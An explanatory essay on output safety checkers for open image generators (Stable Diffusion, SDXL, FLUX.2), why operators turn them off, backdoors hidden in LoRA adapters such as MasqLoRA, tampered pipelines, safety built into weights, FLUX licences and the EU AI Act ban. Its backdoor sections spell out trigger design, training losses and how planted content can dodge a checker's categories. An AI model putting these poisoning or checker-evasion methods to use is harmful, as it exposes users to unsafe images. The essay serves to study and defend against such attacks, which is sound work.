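The original Stable Diffusion pipeline in Hugging Face's Diffusers library runs a checker by default, but the user can disable it. Version 0.5.1 of Diffusers made this easier, according to a post in *Lesson 9 official topic*, a thread on the forum of the fast.ai machine-learning course. The SDXL pipeline has no checker unless the user adds one.

FLUX is a newer family of open models from Black Forest Labs. The company released FLUX.2 [dev] on 25 November 2025 and the faster FLUX.2 [klein] models on 15 January 2026, according to its code repository, *FLUX.2* (2025). The [dev] repository includes filters for sexual content and copyright infringement at both the input and the output, according to its model card, *FLUX.2-dev*. But the card's sample code for Diffusers generates and saves an image without calling either filter, so a developer who copies it has no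 checker. On its *flux.2-klein-4b* page, NVIDIA tells users of the smallest [klein] model to add content filtering themselves.

According to the card, FLUX.2 [dev] is also available through ComfyUI, a local program in which people build a pipeline by connecting blocks. The finished image goes through a checker only if the person who built the pipeline connected one.

The hosting company Replicate turns on a safety checker for SDXL, Flux and all fine-tuned versions of both when people use them on its website, according to its *Safety checking* page. Developers who call the same models from their own programs can turn the checker off.

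| Model and source | Output checker |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1 in Diffusers | On by default, optional |
| SDXL in Diffusers | None, but users can add one |
| FLUX.2 [dev], developer's repository | Supplied |
| FLUX.2 [dev], Diffusers sample on the model card | None called |
| SDXL and Flux on Replicate's website | On |
| SDXL and Flux through Replicate's programming interface | Optional |

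Nobody appears to have measured what share of projects or hosted services run without a checker. El Khader and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most diffusion models use the filter in Diffusers, but gave no figures. Hugging Face recorded 320,657 downloads of FLUX.2 [dev] in one month, but that count does not show whether people ran the model with a checker.

### Why honest operators drop the checker

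False positives are the reason people give most often. In the fast.ai thread *Weird behavior with StableDiffusionSafetyChecker*, a user who had trained a model on pictures of a toy cat asked for the toy flying a plane. The checker flagged one of the results, and the user disabled it. Schramowski (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, needed a classifier to count unsafe images and rejected Stable Diffusion's own because of its high false positive rate, choosing Q16 and NudeNet instead. A programming guide, Packt's *Turning off the model safety checker*, suggests switching it off temporarily during testing because false alarms return black images. (The guide also describes the checker as looking for violent content, which it has no concept for.)

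Replicate says it lets developers run models without the safety checker because the checker can be too restrictive and developers need flexibility. The post about Diffusers 0.5.1 describes the option to remove the checker as meant only for experiments and research. It includes a request not to use the option in anything public-facing and a warning that doing so might breach the model's licence.

If a user gives harmless prompts to a clean generator, almost every block will be a false positive, and the user will reasonably conclude that the checker is only a nuisance. A poisoned generator could produce images from the same prompts that the checker should block, but the user may have removed the checker by then.

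Memory and speed are weaker reasons for running without a checker, at least for the older Stable Diffusion checker. Memory is scarce on home computers, and to fit FLUX.2 [dev] on a consumer graphics card, the sample code uses a compressed copy of the model and sends the prompt to a remote server for encoding. But the older checker's CLIP image encoder has roughly 300 million parameters, about 1% of the model's 32 billion. A vision-language checker with 7 billion would add more than a fifth to the model's parameter count.

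Some artists and doctors can't use a checker that blocks breasts, because their programs draw anatomical illustrations or simulate mammograms. The operators of these programs could instead use a checker that allows nudity but still blocks hateful or violent images, which would keep some protection against a poisoned generator.

An operator who objects to black squares could also let the checker record its verdicts without blocking anything. If speed is the problem, it can check a random sample. Suppose a poisoned generator produces 50 harmful images, the operator checks a tenth of all images, and the checker detects 90% of the harmful ones it receives. (These figures are invented.) The chance of at least one detection is

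1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.9)^50 = 99%

Even if the service blocked every image it detected, about 45 of the 50 would still reach users, so this can help discover an attack but would do little to contain it. Someone also has to review the flagged images, or the real detections will go unnoticed among the false positives.

### A backdoor in an adapter

An attacker may supply only a small file that the operator adds to a model they already have. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a common method for making such files, which are called adapters. It leaves each of the model's large weight matrices alone and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

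new weights = original weights + B × A

An original matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns contains a million numbers. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they contain only 16,000. People share adapters for particular objects or artistic styles on sites such as Civitai, where popular ones have hundreds of thousands of downloads.

Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When LoRA Betrays*, describe MasqLoRA, a method for hiding a backdoor in an adapter. The adapter draws cars normally when the prompt mentions a car, but "cool car" produces a cat. Ordinary LoRA training on such examples mostly fails, with a success rate of 5.4%, because "car" and "cool car" have similar embeddings and a small adapter has difficulty learning opposite responses to them. MasqLoRA therefore makes two changes to the training. The first is an additional loss for the trigger:

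trigger loss = (1 − similarity to "cat")² + (1 + similarity to "car")²

Both terms use cosine similarity, and the loss falls as the trigger's embedding moves toward the target and away from the ordinary word. The second change weights errors on poisoned examples up to six times as heavily as usual at the noisiest denoising steps, when the picture's overall layout takes shape.

Lyu and colleagues trained adapters on data that was 30% poisoned, with cats, dogs and planes as the targets. They generated 5,000 images of a "cool car" for each target and classified them with the multimodal model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average success rate was 99.8% on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 99.6% on SDXL.

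They then hid unsafe images in adapters for six artistic styles. The trigger was "high-quality", which many people habitually add to their prompts, so an innocent user would probably set it off within a few requests. Success rates ranged from 75.1% to 88.1%. The averages in this table are calculated from the rates for the six styles.

| Planted content | Average success rate | Stable Diffusion checker has a concept for it |
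|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 82.7% | Yes |
| Violence | 83.0% | No |
| Horror | 80.2% | No |
| Gore | 79.1% | No |
| Deformity | 81.2% | No |
| Self-harm | 81.8% | No |

The attack works about equally well for all six, so an attacker can switch from nudity to violence with little loss of effectiveness and avoid the only subject the checker covers. The styles may also help the attacker, since Qu and colleagues found that several classifiers made more mistakes when photographs were turned into oil paintings. Lyu and colleagues didn't run an output checker, so these figures estimate only the emission rate.

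People often load several adapters at once. With four backdoored object adapters, the attack's success rate fell only to 91.6%, while with four style adapters it fell from 81.4% to 65.5%. The quality of normal images also declined, which might lead a user to remove some of the adapters.

An adapter is the easiest case to contain because the operator's own program still loads the model, generates the picture and passes it to whatever checker the operator chose. The same is true of a file with a complete set of generator weights. Replicate's rule of checking all fine-tuned versions of SDXL and Flux on its website would therefore cover a poisoned version if its checker recognises the content.

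The operator can also test an adapter before using it. Lyu and colleagues propose comparing how similar "car" and "cool car" are in the base model and in the model with the adapter. A clean adapter changes the similarity slightly, whereas their backdoored adapter made it collapse. The test requires guessing the trigger, which is practical for common adjectives but not for every possible phrase. They also don't show that it works on adapters other than their own.

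### A complete pipeline from a stranger

The situation is worse if the attacker supplies the whole pipeline, because they could leave out the safety checker or include one that passes every image. Some uploaded pipelines come with their own checker. *SD-GPR1200-dup-pruned*, which the user SafeVLLMs uploaded to Hugging Face, includes folders for a text encoder, a denoising network, a feature extractor and a safety checker. Nothing suggests that anybody tampered with this upload.

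Loading a trusted copy of the checker solves most of this problem, but the operator should also replace the feature extractor, which resizes the finished image and adjusts its colour values before the checker receives it. Bad settings could distort the checker's copy so much that even a genuine checker couldn't recognise what it shows, while the user still gets the original image.

A model card doesn't guarantee that the safety checker runs. On one Hugging Face card, the model's intended use is with the safety checker, but the uploader can write this whether or not the program runs one. The operator can test for a working checker by taking a few images it should block and sending them through the same route as the generator's output. If none are blocked, the checker is missing or isn't working.

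A stranger's web service leaves the user even less to inspect, because the pipeline runs on somebody else's computer.

### Safety inside the weights

Anyone who runs the code can leave out an external checker, so some researchers want to build the protection into the model itself. *Buster* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that external filters depend on labelled data, have difficulty with unfamiliar kinds of unsafe content, and can be "easily removed at the code level" in open models.

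Zhao and colleagues' alternative, Buster, uses a backdoor as protection. It builds on Struppek and colleagues' attack, using teacher-student training to fine-tune the text encoder so that a prompt with an unsafe meaning gets the embedding of a harmless one. The generator then draws the harmless scene, and there is no separate program for a user to leave out. Training takes five minutes, and Zhao and colleagues report that the method removed at least 91.2% of unsafe content in their tests.

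This is a good argument about users who want unsafe images. Zhao and colleagues assume an adversary who can switch off filters and write clever prompts but can't retrain the model. A poisoner can retrain the model but can't change the code on the operator's server. An operator who wants protection has no reason to remove the filter, so it hardly matters that removing it is easy.

Buster also acts on the meaning of the prompt, and "high-quality, oil painting style" has no unsafe meaning to redirect. An adapter like MasqLoRA could still produce an unsafe image from it. The two might interfere, because MasqLoRA moves its trigger toward the embedding of an unsafe text, and in Buster's encoder that embedding describes something harmless. But MasqLoRA also trains the denoising network on the target images, so this interference may not protect the operator. Testing both in the same model would show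 whether the adapter still works.

Built-in protection in commercial open models has the same limit. Black Forest Labs filtered FLUX.2 [dev]'s training data and then fine-tuned the model several times to suppress certain concepts. A final outside evaluation used about 2,800 prompts and images meant to produce sexual images of children or of people who hadn't consented. The company reports that the model resisted better than other leading open models. However, the evaluation tested the released weights, so its results may not hold once an attacker fine-tunes them. For example, Wu and colleagues' fine-tuning undid the benefit of Stable Diffusion v2's filtered training data for one prompt.

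An external checker is safer from this kind of attack because its weights are in a separate file that the attacker's training doesn't change. The objection about labelled data still applies, and an external checker won't help if it has no category for the planted content. But the operator can replace it in an afternoon without retraining or even understanding the generator.

### What the FLUX licences require

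A licence can require operators to keep a checker that the code lets them omit. Section 2(e) of Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* requires users either to maintain content filters, whether the company's own or others, or to make sure someone reviews the output before it is distributed or displayed. The requirement also covers fine-tuned versions, and section 4(c) forbids users to remove or bypass the company's protections. The paid version, Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms*, offers the same choice between filtering and review.

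Three features of these terms limit their value against poisoning:

- They concern "unlawful or infringing content". Much gore and many hateful memes are legal, so an operator could comply with a filter that passes them.
- A person who looks through their own images before sharing them satisfies the review option. If the generator is poisoned, that person has already seen the harmful image, so it hasn't been contained.
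- The company supplies its filters "as is" and doesn't promise that they work.

Enforcement is also difficult when people run a model at home. Black Forest Labs writes that it may contact known deployers at random to verify that they have filters or manual review, but it can't do this with users it doesn't know about. Still, the licence gives a company a reason to install a checker before anything goes wrong, since operating without one can end its right to use the model.

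### The EU ban from December 2026

The European Union has added two bans to its AI Act through an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. They apply from 2 December 2026, as Slovenia's communications regulator confirms in AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, prohibits AI systems that generate or manipulate

- realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent (Article 5(1)(ba)), or
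- child sexual abuse material, unless national law provides a defence (Article 5(1)(bb)).

The duties differ for providers, who put a system on the market or into service, and deployers, who use one. A provider breaks the law if the system is intended to produce such material. A provider also breaks it if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" to prevent it reliably and to correct observed or reported misuse. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system in order to make the material. Violations carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

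The articles don't name specific safety measures. Recital 12, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists possible measures, including output controls, content filtering, cleaning the training data, refusal training and ways for people to report abuse. Measures count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Recitals aren't binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

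For an open model, a checker that users can disable with one setting may not be enough. Under the recital, providers should take account of foreseeable circumvention that needs no significant technical modification, and changing a setting hardly seems significant. Corrective measures should also be reasonable given how the provider releases the system, and the recital gives open-source releases as an example. The developer of an open model therefore has a reason to build some protection into the weights, as Zhao and colleagues recommend, while a company that runs its own service can rely more on an output checker that its users can't access.

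How the ban treats a poisoned generator is less clear. The recital excludes accidental generation from the ban on use, so a deployer whose generator unexpectedly produces prohibited material would not be liable under that rule. But a company that downloads a model and offers it to the public under its own name may count as a provider. A backdoor lets anyone who has the trigger reproduce the material. Courts would have to decide whether the material was reasonably foreseeable to a company that didn't know about the backdoor, and the answer could depend on where the company got the model. Once users report the images, the company would find it much harder to argue that they were unforeseeable.

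The ban doesn't cover most of the attacks in the poisoning studies. Hateful memes and gore fall outside it, and so does a picture of an imaginary naked woman, because it doesn't show an identifiable person. An operator could comply fully and still have no protection against those attacks.

The law also affects how operators can test their checkers. Recital 13 on EUR-Lex allows the generation of child sexual abuse material for red-teaming and evaluation of compliance with the ban, but only where national law provides a defence. Operators in a country without that defence can't lawfully produce such images to measure their checker's miss rate and have to rely on tests by an authorised body.
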